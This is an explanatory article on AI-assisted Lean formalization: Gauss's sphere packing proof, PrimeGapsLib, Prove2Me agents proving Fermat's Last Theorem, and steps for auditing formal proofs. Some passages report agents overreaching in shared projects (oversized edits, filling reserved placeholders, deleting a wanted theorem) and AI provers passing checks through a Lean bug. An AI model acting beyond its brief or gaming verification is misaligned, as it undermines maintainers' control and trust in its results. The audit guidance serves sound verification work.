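Defining the magic function in Lean took a lot of design work. On paper, Viazovska's integrals don't need a specified path, because any reasonable path gives the same result. A Lean definition needs a particular path, and the team chose rectangular paths because Mathlib can handle rectangles. Viazovska had proved the two inequalities with interval arithmetic (computer calculation with guaranteed error bounds), but Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had found an algebraic proof. The project adopted Lee's proof partly because it was easier to formalize and partly, as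 Hariharan and colleagues explain, because it gave them a reason to develop the theory in Lean.

They had not yet proved that â = a and b̂ = −b. The proof requires integrating along a path that touches the real line, where the functions being integrated are undefined.

The project already used AI by then. Cameron Freer, a researcher at MIT who writes instructions that help Claude with Lean, submitted 36 pull requests. The maintainers had accepted 16 of them when they wrote their post. In autumn 2025 Math, Inc. showed the maintainers that an early version of Gauss had filled 30 placeholders, including a version of an integral that had held them up for months. The company submitted some of these results, then stopped writing to the maintainers.

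### What Gauss did

On 30 January 2026 Jesse Han, the chief executive of Math, Inc., met Hariharan and his doctoral supervisor, Jeremy Avigad, in Pittsburgh. Han asked for help with dimension 24. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and Han replied that Gauss had already finished it.

Gauss took five days, starting from the human code and blueprint. Hariharan (2026) opened a forum thread, *Discussion for Autoformalization*, where others could ask how much help Gauss had received. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. answered that nobody had changed the blueprint or given Gauss mathematical hints, as people had for the strong prime number theorem. People did ask Gauss to upgrade the code to a newer version of Lean, reorganize the files and correct a tactic. Poiroux merged the result with the latest human code himself. He declined to publish the intermediate history, so outsiders can't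 check what happened during the five days.

The main missing piece was the awkward path. Gauss handled it with a version of the Poincaré lemma, which implies that in a region without holes, suitable integrals depend only on the endpoints of the path. The maintainers checked that Gauss had not changed any definitions and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms. They also had David Renshaw, an engineer at the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, run a separate checking program on the proof.

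While they were doing this, Gauss finished dimension 24. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* reports that this took two weeks, with the original paper as the only input and Gauss searching the literature when it needed to. Gauss had no blueprint, but it could build on the dimension 8 development, including definitions and theory that people had written, and the proof in dimension 24 follows the same strategy.

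| Stage | Lines of Lean | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Human project before Gauss finished it | About 20,000 | Hariharan and colleagues |
| Dimension 8 complete | 80,000, later cut to 60,000 | Hariharan and colleagues |
| Before adding dimension 24 | 70,000 | Math, Inc. |
| Peak size | 500,000 | Math, Inc. |
| Release with both dimensions | About 200,000 | Math, Inc. |

The two sources' line counts for dimension 8 differ by 10,000, probably because they are for different versions. Math, Inc. also reports that the human team had expected dimension 8 to take another six months. Even if that estimate is right, the five days depended on nearly two years of earlier work, so they are weak evidence of how long Gauss would have needed without it. Dimension 24 is better evidence of what Gauss could do alone.

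### The dispute

Hariharan told *Scientific American* ("What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work") that his team had worked on the project for two years before Math, Inc. solved it. They had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the formalization. Hariharan had already completed his master's thesis, which was also based on the project.

In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) writes that Math, Inc. had chosen to work in secret, and he repeats Matthew Ballard's name for what it did, "drive-by proving". The maintainers worried that the company might present the result as a success for AI alone, although it rested on the work of people who were mostly early in their careers and needed the credit. They also worried that it might declare the project finished, which would leave little reason to improve the code. Avigad calls the formalization on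 its own "close to worthless", because nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem. The participants wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work.

Poiroux told the magazine that the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. It then tried dimension 8 as a test and was surprised to get a complete proof. He admitted that in the excitement the company had not fully considered the consequences. He understood why its actions might have looked like deliberate secrecy, and he promised more care in future.

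Math, Inc. gives a slightly different account in its announcement, saying that after its early successes it set itself the goal of completing the rest of the project. Finishing may have been planned or a surprise, but in both accounts the company knew whose project it was working on and could have told the maintainers.

The two sides agreed on a joint announcement, published on 23 February. Math, Inc.'s version names the people who led the project, and the company promised to help clean up the code publicly. Poiroux is a co-author of the project's paper. Avigad described the community as cautiously optimistic.

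Part of the problem is that a `sorry` in a shared project may be an invitation to fill the gap, but it may also mark a task that someone has reserved or a step that depends on an unsettled decision. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* reports an experiment that replayed the history of nine human Lean projects and, at each of more than 6,000 steps, asked an AI agent to make the next change. Between 59% and 92% of the definitions that agents modified contained a `sorry`, compared with 19% of those that people modified. Over the same history, people removed 4,913 definitions, while the three agents removed 57, 408 and 618. A typical human modification changed 20 characters, and a typical agent modification changed 84 to 150. The instructions were deliberately vague, so an agent with a clear brief might behave better. But the pattern matches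 what the maintainers received from Gauss, which was a proof with every gap filled that still needed a great deal of tidying.

### A finished proof and a usable library

Two lemmas about even numbers show the difference between code for one proof and code for a library:

```lean
lemma aux_17 : Even (4 + 10) := ⟨7, rfl⟩

theorem Even.add {α : Type*} [AddCommSemigroup α] {a b : α} :
    Even a → Even b → Even (a + b)
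```

The lemma `aux_17` proves that 4 + 10 is even, which is enough for a proof that needs only that fact. Mathlib's `Even.add` proves that the sum of any two even elements is even, whether they are integers, polynomials or anything else with a commutative addition. Its name also describes its content, so people can often guess it.

Gauss's code has many lemmas of the first kind. Hariharan and colleagues found that it proved 4 = 2 + 2, as well as special cases of Fourier transforms that Mathlib already covers in general. It also defined the width of a cusp, a quantity attached to a group of symmetries, for groups of whole-number matrices. Christopher Birkbeck, one of the maintainers, pointed out in the forum thread that Mathlib's definition also covers matrices of real numbers. He thought it was still hard for AI systems to prove more than the current goal requires.

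The new definitions are a related problem. Birkbeck asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to count them, and it found 161. One of them, `bContourWeight`, is just a name for the function e^(πiuz). Mathlib has many lemmas about exponentials, but none mention `bContourWeight`, so a user has to unfold the definition before applying any. A good library definition comes with its own lemmas (programmers call these its API). Birkbeck found that Gauss's definitions generally had none, with the cusp width as an exception. Buzzard thought that such small definitions arguably help to organize a proof but otherwise make things harder.

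Some of Gauss's proofs are hundreds of lines long, which causes the same compilation and maintenance problems as in its proof of the strong prime number theorem. Gauss also repeated arguments instead of turning them into lemmas, so maintainers have to make the same repair in several places.

Automatically shortening the code doesn't make it a library either. After the dimension 8 proof, Gauss removed about a quarter of the lines. It also removed a general theorem on modular forms that the main proof did not need but that Birkbeck wanted for Mathlib. Birkbeck mentioned this in the thread, and Poiroux restored the theorem within the hour. Hariharan and colleagues report that producing the original 80,000 lines was easier than cutting them to 60,000.

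Three days after the announcement, a visitor to the project found that its main branch still had `sorry` in place of the theorem's proof. Gauss's proof was in a separate pull request (#341). The maintainers have said they will merge the code only after people have edited it to the project's standard, and have asked for volunteers to help.

### PrimeGapsLib, built to be reused

Axiom Math set out to produce a library, PrimeGapsLib, which formalizes the theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. A collaboration called Polymath8b proved the theorem after breakthroughs by Yitang Zhang and James Maynard. According to Axiom Math, its team wrote the blueprint, its agent AxiomProver wrote the Lean code, and the team then reviewed the code and used in-house tools to organize it into a library. Hariharan and Bhavik Mehta, another maintainer of the sphere packing project, are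 among the mathematical contributors.

The proof starts with 50 whole numbers h₁, …, h₅₀, the largest 246 more than the smallest. They are chosen so that for every prime p, there is some n for which p divides none of the numbers n + h₁, …, n + h₅₀. The goal is to show that for infinitely many n, at least two of the numbers n + h₁, …, n + h₅₀ are prime. The proof gives each n a weight and shows that the weighted average number of primes among these 50 numbers is greater than 1. The weights come from a sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing multiples of small primes.

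Axiom Math's blueprint makes a good case that the sieve is reusable. Many of the estimates depend on only a few properties of the function involved. The blueprint packages these properties as a "sieve datum", which consists of a function, a modulus and four constants, then proves the estimates for any sieve datum and applies them to two. The definition that measures how evenly primes are spread also works for any set of whole numbers. Morrison notes in *Bounded gaps between primes* that Mathlib has no sieve of this kind, so this one doesn't duplicate existing work.

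But the main theorem is conditional. It assumes the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, which says that primes are spread almost evenly among remainders, on average over many divisors. In outline, the theorem has this form:

```lean
theorem gaps_at_most_246 (h : BombieriVinogradov) :
    ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ p < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ q ≤ p + 246
```

Mathematicians have accepted the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem since 1965, so assuming it casts no doubt on the bound of 246. It does limit the library, because anyone who wants the unconditional result must first formalize that substantial theorem. The assumption is a hypothesis, so `#print axioms` would not list it, and a reader has to find it in the theorem's statement, though the blueprint also discloses it.

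Both uses of the sieve datum are also in the same proof. The blueprint fixes some choices throughout, such as how small a prime must be to be treated separately, and a different sieve argument might need other choices. Axiom names no outside project that uses the library.

Newer bounds offer a natural test of whether PrimeGapsLib is reusable. Julia Stadlmann has since lowered the bound to 240, and *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes*, by Charton, Hong and colleagues, lowered it to 212. (A commenter on Hacker News reported that OpenAI had announced 186.) Eight of the nine people who proved the 212 bound also worked on PrimeGapsLib. Formalizing that bound mostly by reusing the existing sieve, whether they or others did it, would be much stronger evidence than two applications within one proof. For now, the claim of reusability is based on the library's design.

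### Mathlib's review queue

A person must review even well-organized AI code before it can enter Mathlib. In August 2024 the library had about 1,000 open pull requests. Michael Rothgang estimated in *Number of open PRs* (Tan, 2024) that about 200 were ready for review and about 150 were waiting for other changes. Kim Morrison, a maintainer, jokingly called the total an "embarrassing disaster", and another contributor replied that a queue of 200 was not so bad. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman wrote that the pool was growing by 2026, partly because of AI coding tools. *MathlibPR*, which tests whether language models can help with reviews, describes human review as the bottleneck on the library's growth.

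Mathlib's basic rules cover all code, so an AI-written proof must pass the same tests and get the same maintainer approval as a human one. Contributors have argued more about disclosure. In a September 2025 discussion, one contributor compared AI to a friend who had helped with the work and deserved a mention, and added that reviewers would look for different things if they knew AI had been used. Niels Voss warned that treating work worse just because AI helped would encourage people to hide their use of AI. Chris Henson liked seeing Claude marked as a co-author in the record of changes.

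The prime number theorem project, PNT+, keeps more detailed records. In January 2026 Pietro Monticone said that he noted which results people had proved by hand, which the AI system Aristotle had proved and a person had shortened, and which statements Aristotle had disproved and a person had corrected. The project also gives AI routine work. One batch of ten tasks included many small conversions between known estimates, and its announcement recommended most of the tasks for beginners or AI tools.

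Some people would rather keep AI-written mathematics out of Mathlib but still make it available. In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) wrote that most maintainers seemed "kind of horrified" by the idea of letting AI write Mathlib. But he needed many facts about elliptic curves for his formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he thought AI could already produce them, in poorly written code with proofs ten times too long. He asked what was wrong with that. Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a separate library, called "merely true", for such results. Its users would get the theorems without Mathlib's maintainers having to review the proofs.

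AI could also do some of the reviewing. Joseph Myers suggested using it for the mechanical parts of a Mathlib review, and Morrison (2026), in *botbaki*, pointed him to a tool that already did this. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, goes further in Tau Ceti, one of its projects for September 2026 to February 2027. Mathematicians choose what to formalize, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge every pull request against published criteria before it can join the library. Tau Ceti's current topics include partial differential equations and algebraic groups.

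## Coordinating dozens of agents: Fermat's Last Theorem

When Gauss finished the sphere packing proof in dimension 8, people had already written the main definitions and a plan. Most of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had no such groundwork in Lean, and the proof is far too long for a single agent. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude formalized it in 11 days, after earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic attributes this success to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared record of what agents have stated and proved.

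### Why agents get in each other's way

An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in working memory, so on a long job it has to drop or summarize its earlier work. It also has no information about other agents' work unless somebody records it. Anthropic's post on the project reports that the first attempts had some early success, but that the agents quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build Prove2Me, adds that the agents also duplicated work.

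Duplicated lemmas waste effort, but incompatible definitions do more damage. Suppose two agents both need even numbers:

```lean
def EvenA (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
def EvenB (n : Nat) : Prop := n % 2 = 0
```

An agent whose hypotheses mention `EvenB` can't use a theorem about `EvenA` until somebody proves that the two definitions agree. That proof takes only a few lines. But the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs modular curves, which mathematicians define in several very different ways, and proving that two of those definitions agree is a substantial project.

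*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems. If one agent misstates a lemma, every proof that uses it inherits the mistake. And if agents fill in placeholders in the same files, their edits conflict. Lean also recompiles everything that depends on a changed file, even when only a proof has changed. Some earlier projects had agents submit changes through a single queue, as programmers often do, but the queue became the bottleneck.

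### How Prove2Me works

The unit of work on Prove2Me is a card, which holds one theorem. It contains a plain-language description of the theorem, the list of files it imports, and the formal statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. Proofs go in separate files. A card for a small lemma might contain this:

```lean
theorem square_even (n : Nat) (h : n % 2 = 0) : n * n % 2 = 0 := by
  sorry
```

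Another agent, working on a card about fourth powers, can use the lemma before anyone has proved it:

```lean
import Theorems.Thm_square_even

theorem solution (n : Nat) (h : n % 2 = 0) :
    (n * n) * (n * n) % 2 = 0 :=
  square_even (n * n) (square_even n h)
```

Chen and colleagues call a proof like this a proof-sketch. It shows that the theorem about fourth powers holds if `square_even` does. Work on the platform then goes as follows:

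1. An agent searches the descriptions of existing cards and posts a new statement only if it finds nothing suitable.
2. The platform compiles the statement and adds it to a shared dependency graph. Nobody can edit it after that.
3. An agent submits a proof as a theorem named `solution`. The platform checks that it proves exactly the statement on the card and that the file contains no `sorry` or new axioms of its own.
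4. If the proof imports unproved cards, those become separate tasks that any agent can take.
5. When agents have proved all the imported cards, the platform marks the card above them as proved.

An agent that has lost its earlier context can use the graph to look up which statements are still open and what each is for. Keeping proofs separate from statements also saves computing time. An agent proving `square_even` doesn't have to compile the theorem about fourth powers, and an agent using `square_even` loads only its statement.

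Agents can't edit statements because a change could break every proof that imports them. If a statement is false, an agent can submit a proof of its negation, and somebody has to post a corrected card. This happened when agents formalized Hao Huang's proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture. One agent built a proof-sketch on a lemma named `gotsman_linial`, and another agent disproved the lemma. The first agent then posted `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, which added a missing boundary condition, and this version completed that part of the proof.

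On an ordinary Prove2Me project, a person checks the main theorem, its definitions and a list of intermediate milestones. To help, an agent that hasn't seen the source back-translates each Lean statement. Fermat's Last Theorem needs much less checking, because its statement is essentially this:

```lean
theorem fermat_last_theorem (x y z n : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y)
    (hz : 0 < z) (hn : 2 < n) : x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
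```

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, powers and inequalities, so readers don't have to check any definitions the agents wrote. A bad definition in the proof could have stopped the agents from finishing, but it could not have weakened the final theorem.

The failed attempts are some evidence that shared state matters, but they are not a controlled test. Anthropic gives no details of them, such as how long they lasted or which model they used. The successful run also kept some of their work, which makes up about 7% of the final code, excluding generated boilerplate. Chen and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own case studies can't separate the effect of the platform from that of newer models. Tianyi Peng, who started the Fermat project at Anthropic, also leads the Columbia group that developed the platform, Prove2Me.

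### From a counterexample to a contradiction

The agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof. It begins by reducing the theorem to odd prime exponents. Every n greater than 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime p, and Fermat proved the case n = 4. If n = pm and xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, then xᵐ, yᵐ and zᵐ solve the equation with exponent p.

Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, where a, b and c have no common factor. The proof turns this solution into an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. Named after Gerhard Frey, the curve is

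y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

The points that give zero when added to themselves p times form a two-dimensional space over the integers modulo p. Symmetries of the algebraic numbers move these points around, and one can write each symmetry's effect as a 2 × 2 matrix. This system of matrices is the curve's mod p representation. The proof derives a contradiction from it in four steps:

1. **Irreducibility.** Barry Mazur's work implies that the symmetries don't all preserve the same line in this space.
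2. **Modularity.** For each prime ℓ, let N be the number of solutions of the curve's equation modulo ℓ. Wiles's argument shows that the numbers ℓ − N are, with finitely many exceptions, coefficients of a modular form, one of the highly symmetric functions that Viazovska also used for sphere packing.
3. **Level lowering.** Every modular form of this kind has a level, a whole number that describes its symmetries. The discriminant, a number that shows at which primes the curve degenerates, is (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸ for a suitably arranged Frey curve. Apart from the power of 2, this is a perfect p-th power. Kenneth Ribet's theorem uses this fact to find a modular form of level 2 with the same mod p representation.
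4. **Contradiction.** No modular form of the required kind has level 2, so a, b and c can't exist.

Wiles's main difficulty was proving that the curve is modular. His argument starts with the prime 3. If the curve's mod 3 representation is irreducible, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem shows that the representation comes from a modular form. A modularity lifting theorem then extends this result from arithmetic modulo 3 to arithmetic modulo 9, 27, 81 and so on, which is enough to prove modularity.

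The lifting theorem is that two rings, R and T, are equal. R describes all extensions of the mod 3 representation that satisfy certain conditions, and T describes the ones that come from modular forms. The extension given by the Frey curve must therefore come from a modular form.

If the mod 3 representation does not meet the theorem's conditions, Wiles switches to the prime 5. He finds a second elliptic curve with the same mod 5 representation as the first and a suitable mod 3 representation. The argument at 3 proves that the second curve is modular, so the mod 5 representation the two curves share comes from a modular form. The lifting theorem at 5 then proves that the first curve is modular.

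### Why primes from 17 up were enough

Kevin Buzzard explains in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that Claude's version of this argument works only for p ≥ 17. The restriction comes from the part based on Mazur's work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, this part compares two special points, called cusps, on a modular curve. The order of the difference between the cusps is the smallest positive number of copies of it that add up to zero, and the argument fails if the order is 1.

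The order is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms. For p = 5, 7 and 13 the fractions are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the order is 1 and the argument fails. For p = 11 the fraction is 5/6, so the order is 5. From p = 17 on, the fraction is greater than 1, so the order is too.

The missing primes did not matter because a team that included Christopher Birkbeck, one of the sphere packing maintainers, had already formalized Fermat's Last Theorem for odd regular primes. Ernst Kummer proved this case in the nineteenth century by factoring xᵖ + yᵖ using complex p-th roots of 1. Numbers built from these roots don't always factor uniquely into primes, and p is regular if this failure is mild enough for Kummer's argument to work. Every odd prime below 37 is regular, so his theorem covers all the exponents that Claude's argument misses. Both cover the primes from 17 to 31.

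### The eleven days

Anthropic launched the run in the early hours of 7 August 2026. The agents wrote statements, checked each other's statements and proved them. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth.

| Part of the proof | Finished |
|---|---|
| Switch from the prime 3 to the prime 5 | Day 2 |
| Irreducibility, from Mazur's work | Day 5, about 9:40 pm |
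| Langlands–Tunnell theorem | Day 11, 11:05 am |
| Modularity lifting (R = T) | Day 11, 10:00 pm |
| Ribet's level lowering | Day 11, 10:00 pm; its central step on day 8 |

The platform marked modularity lifting, level lowering and Fermat's Last Theorem as proved within the same minute. The agents had already written the proofs connecting them, which depended on one last unproved statement.

The agents proved the deep theorems only in the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the project's documentation, none of these special cases "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

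#### How people guided the run

According to Anthropic's log, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally encouraged the agents or told them what to work on first. Peng's messages included "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" (the Jacobian is a geometric object built from a curve) and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Gauss had much more help with the strong prime number theorem, when mathematicians rewrote the plan whenever it got stuck. Choosing priorities still takes some knowledge of the proof, and Peng identified the right obstacles.

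The agents also relied on much earlier human work. They followed a published exposition, took the opening reduction from the blueprint of Buzzard's Fermat project at Imperial College London, and adapted 106 files from that project and the one on regular primes.

#### Wrong turns

One kind of mistake the agents made was to include a false claim in a plan. On day 3, an agent's argument assumed that every function in a certain family has a series expansion with bounded denominators. After another agent objected, the first agent expanded 1/(pj + 1), where j is a standard modular function, and found higher and higher powers of p in the denominators. It gave up its plan but noted that the statement it wanted to prove might still be true.

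The agents also posted false statements. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, since a false statement can't be proved and any proof sketch that relies on it is wasted. On day 9, agents found that a statement was false as written and corrected it. They finished the branch of the proof that contained it less than three hours after finding the error.

Reviewers also made mistakes. On the last evening, an agent approved a lemma about two maps f and g between elliptic curves or similar objects, reasoning that if r·f = r·g for some whole number r, then f = g. This holds for maps that respect addition, but the lemma also allowed maps that don't. If P is a nonzero point with r·P = 0, then f and f + P are different maps that become equal after multiplication by r. Similarly, on a clock face, doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6. Another agent objected, and the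 reviewer found its error and decided to post a correction. The agents finished the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem about an hour and a half later.

Earlier that day, a reviewer had approved another false lemma because it checked one case with a general argument instead of a calculation. A second agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma. More review by calculation might be an easy way to improve such systems.

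The agents were poor at estimating difficulty. One lemma was labeled "days", but on day 4 an agent noticed that proving it required Ribet's theorem, which the project expected to take months. On the morning of day 5, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but the agents finished it that night. On day 10, a step that another agent expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

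Claude chose most of the excerpts in the log, and Anthropic has not independently verified their mathematics. The excerpts show the kinds of errors that occurred and how agents caught them, but not how often agents made errors or how much time they lost.

#### After the last card

At first, "proved" on Prove2Me meant only that the platform had checked each proof against the statements it imported. When a person on the team asked whether the theorem was now formalized, an agent answered that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The re-check had to confirm that every proof compiled from source and that no theorems assumed each other in a loop. The team recompiled all the cards the next morning and built them as a single Lean project the day after. A comparator and an independent checker also accepted the result.

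### What it took

The final proof uses 29,511 theorems on cards, and about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files. Dividing Anthropic's totals by the number of cards gives these averages:

| | Total | Per theorem on a card (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million | About 440 |
| Lines without generated boilerplate | About 10.5 million | About 356 |
| Smaller lemmas | About 533,000 | About 18 |
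| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 203,000 |

By the same arithmetic, the agents produced about 460 tokens per line of the finished proof. A line of Lean usually takes a few dozen tokens at most, so most of the output must have been reasoning, failed attempts, messages and reviews. The true ratio may be higher, because the six billion tokens probably exclude the failed attempts, which account for roughly 735,000 of the lines (7% of 10.5 million).

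The line count also exaggerates the amount of mathematics. In an assessment reprinted in the log, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Duplication persisted despite Prove2Me because its search covers the cards but not the smaller lemmas inside individual proofs, which other agents can't easily find. The duplication also makes the code harder to maintain. After an upgrade of Lean and Mathlib, about a fifth of the proof files needed individual repair.

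#### Estimating the cost

Anthropic has not published the run's cost. The run used an internal model that the company describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which costs $50 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Model Pricing*, 2026). At that price, six billion output tokens would cost $300,000, or about $10 per theorem on a card. The 50% discount for batch processing would reduce the total to $150,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newer model at $40 per million, so the same output would cost $240,000 without the discount.

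These figures exclude failed attempts, the computers that ran Lean, and input tokens, which agents use constantly as they reread instructions, files and error messages. Each billion input tokens would add $10,000 at Fable 5.1's standard price, or $250 if the model read them from a cache. The $300,000 is therefore best read as a lower estimate of what a customer would pay for a similar run at standard prices. Anthropic's own cost could be lower, because it doesn't pay standard prices.

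Smaller projects cost far less. Chen and colleagues report that two contributors with six agents formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms (methods for repeated choices under uncertainty) in 13 days, with 151,000 lines of Lean. They estimate the cost at $400, based on two consumer subscriptions of about $200 a month. The $100,000 textbook project by Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues produced 130,000 lines. The 250-fold difference in cost is not a reliable measure of how much Prove2Me saves, because the projects differed in difficulty and in the models they used, and only one was billed at metered prices. Still, the bandit project shows that a person with an ordinary subscription can now attempt a project of this size. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes) in three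 days.

### Buzzard's assessment

Buzzard, who had funding to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code himself, ran the comparator, and reported that "it checks out". On a machine with 96 processor cores, compiling took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. Moving between files in Lean was slow even on a machine with 500 GB of memory that Anthropic had given him access to. He found the proof easier to explore through web pages that Anthropic supplied.

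He also wrote that the work "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof was correct, and most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he could tell, the formalization followed the early literature and added no new ideas. This is a fair judgement of the theorem, but formalization also checks the particular written argument it follows. After thirty years of expert scrutiny there was little left to find, so one would expect the project only to confirm the result.

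Buzzard was excited about autoformalization. If a group of AI agents can formalize thousands of pages of literature in 11 days, he expects mathematicians to one day formalize new research as they produce it. He is especially interested in the Langlands program, a web of conjectures and theorems linking number theory with other fields, because he worries about gaps in its literature. Some papers rely on results that are "known to the experts" but that nobody has written down properly. An agent that must prove every step would expose these assumptions. He told Anthropic that the agents' work was "now robust enough to be built upon", since later parts of the proof relied on earlier ones. Superinteressante's *Como o Claude Code formalizou o Último Teorema de Fermat* reports that he told *Nature* that this would have been fantasy two years earlier.

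Fermat's Last Theorem is a favourable test of that forecast, though. Experts have explained and simplified its proof many times, and in the log excerpts, agents recall details of the original papers. On day 5, for example, an agent remembered that the prime 5 needs special care in the Taylor–Wiles argument, worked out why, and confirmed that it caused no problem here. Agents formalizing an obscure or recent paper would have less to recall. Where the paper leaves a gap, they would have to find the missing argument or report that it is missing, as Theo did with Pham's proof. Finding such gaps is one of Buzzard's reasons for formalizing proofs.

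#### What his own project still has to do

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, gave Buzzard £1 million for five years of work, until September 2029. He had never promised the EPSRC a full proof. *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* explains that the first phase would reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, including Mazur's theorem on elliptic curves. Claude went further than Buzzard had promised in that respect, because it proved everything its route needed down to Lean's axioms.

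But the two projects follow different routes. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem* credits the plan for Buzzard's route almost entirely to Richard Taylor, Wiles's former student. This more modern proof avoids both the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and Ribet's theorem and uses a more general modularity lifting theorem. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard planned to prove that theorem informally in lectures before he or his doctoral student Andrew Yang started on the formal proof.

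Buzzard says he still owes the EPSRC a series of contributions to Mathlib that add the basic objects of modern number theory, and an interactive document that lets people explore the modern proof. He can't submit Claude's files to Mathlib as they are, because Mathlib requires general definitions and readable code, but people could use them as a worked reference. He doubts Anthropic will produce the interactive document, since the company formalized the older proof and will probably consider its job done.

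Buzzard also wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. The list price of the output tokens suggests that it may not have, but the costs this leaves out are too uncertain to be sure. The budgets also paid for different things. Anthropic's produced a finished proof that few people will read, while most of Buzzard's remaining work is for human readers and the library they share.

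## Checking a finished formal proof

After Claude's agents finished their formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic's team rebuilt the whole project and ran a comparator and an independent checker on it. Anyone with the code for a formal proof can do the same. These checks are useful because a project that compiles without errors may still depend on a placeholder, a false axiom or an altered definition.

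### What the Lean community asks for

In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) complained that the Lean community had no clear guidance on how to verify an important or disputed theorem. Amateurs had begun to offer Lean code as evidence for their proofs, and professional mathematicians were using AI to formalize results outside their own fields. He asked for better documentation, a thoroughly tested comparator and trusted formal statements of open problems.

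A trusted statement of this kind is a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof and ideally imports only Mathlib. Joseph Myers pointed out in the same thread that many open problems need definitions that Mathlib lacks. Formal Conjectures alone had more than 4,000 lines of such material.

Another participant pointed Rute to the community's existing guide, *Did you prove it?*, which he had not come across. Buzzard doubted that better guidance would help with cranks, who in his view believe their chatbots and read nothing else.

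How much checking a proof needs depends on who produced it. Timothy Chow distinguished people who won't admit a mistake, AI systems that are good at exploiting subtle bugs, and governments with almost unlimited resources. He also thought famous conjectures are easier to check. When a preprint claims that Lean has validated some obscure lemma, an average referee will struggle to confirm that the Lean version is the same lemma.

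In December 2025 Rute didn't know whether anyone used comparator, the tool Lean FRO wrote for this purpose. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* now uses only comparator to decide whether to accept a solution. OpenAI supplied comparator challenge files with ten mathematical results it released in August 2026, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

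### The audit, step by step

Compiling a Lean file runs code, because tactics are programs and a file can define its own. An auditor checking a stranger's proof should therefore work in a disposable virtual machine and keep a separate, untouched copy of the trusted statement.

#### 1. Pin the versions and build from clean

The file `lean-toolchain` names the version of Lean, and `lake-manifest.json` records the exact versions of Mathlib and any other libraries. The auditor should check that Lean's version has no known soundness bug and that Mathlib is the official one, not a modified copy. The next step is to delete everything already compiled and build again:

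```text
cat lean-toolchain
rm -rf .lake
lake exe cache get
lake build
```

The third command downloads a compiled copy of Mathlib, which saves hours but requires trusting that copy. A successful build rules out code that doesn't compile, which Rute says is a common fault in proofs by cranks and AI. It also rules out compiled files that don't match the source, but it doesn't rule out placeholders. Lean's build tool may also skip files that the main target doesn't import, so the auditor should confirm that the build compiled the file containing `main_theorem`.

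#### 2. Search for `sorry`

```text
grep -rnw sorry --include="*.lean" --exclude-dir=.lake .
```

A match isn't always a problem. In OpenAI's August release, the only placeholders are in the challenge files, where they belong.

A text search that finds no placeholders proves little, because a tactic can insert one that appears nowhere in the text. Niels Voss recalled in Rute's thread that in Lean 4.9.0, a failed search tactic could close a goal with `sorry` and give no warning. Some proofs in the DeepSeek-Prover V2 paper turned out to depend on this bug, though apparently nobody had intended the model to cheat.

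#### 3. List the axioms

The command `#print axioms` would have exposed those proofs. Here are a sound theorem and an unsound one that contains no `sorry`:

```lean
theorem excluded_middle (p : Prop) : p ∨ ¬p := Classical.em p

axiom known_result : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem disguised_sum : 2 + 2 = 5 := known_result

#print axioms excluded_middle
#print axioms disguised_sum
```

Lean prints:

```text
'excluded_middle' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
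'disguised_sum' depends on axioms: [known_result]
```

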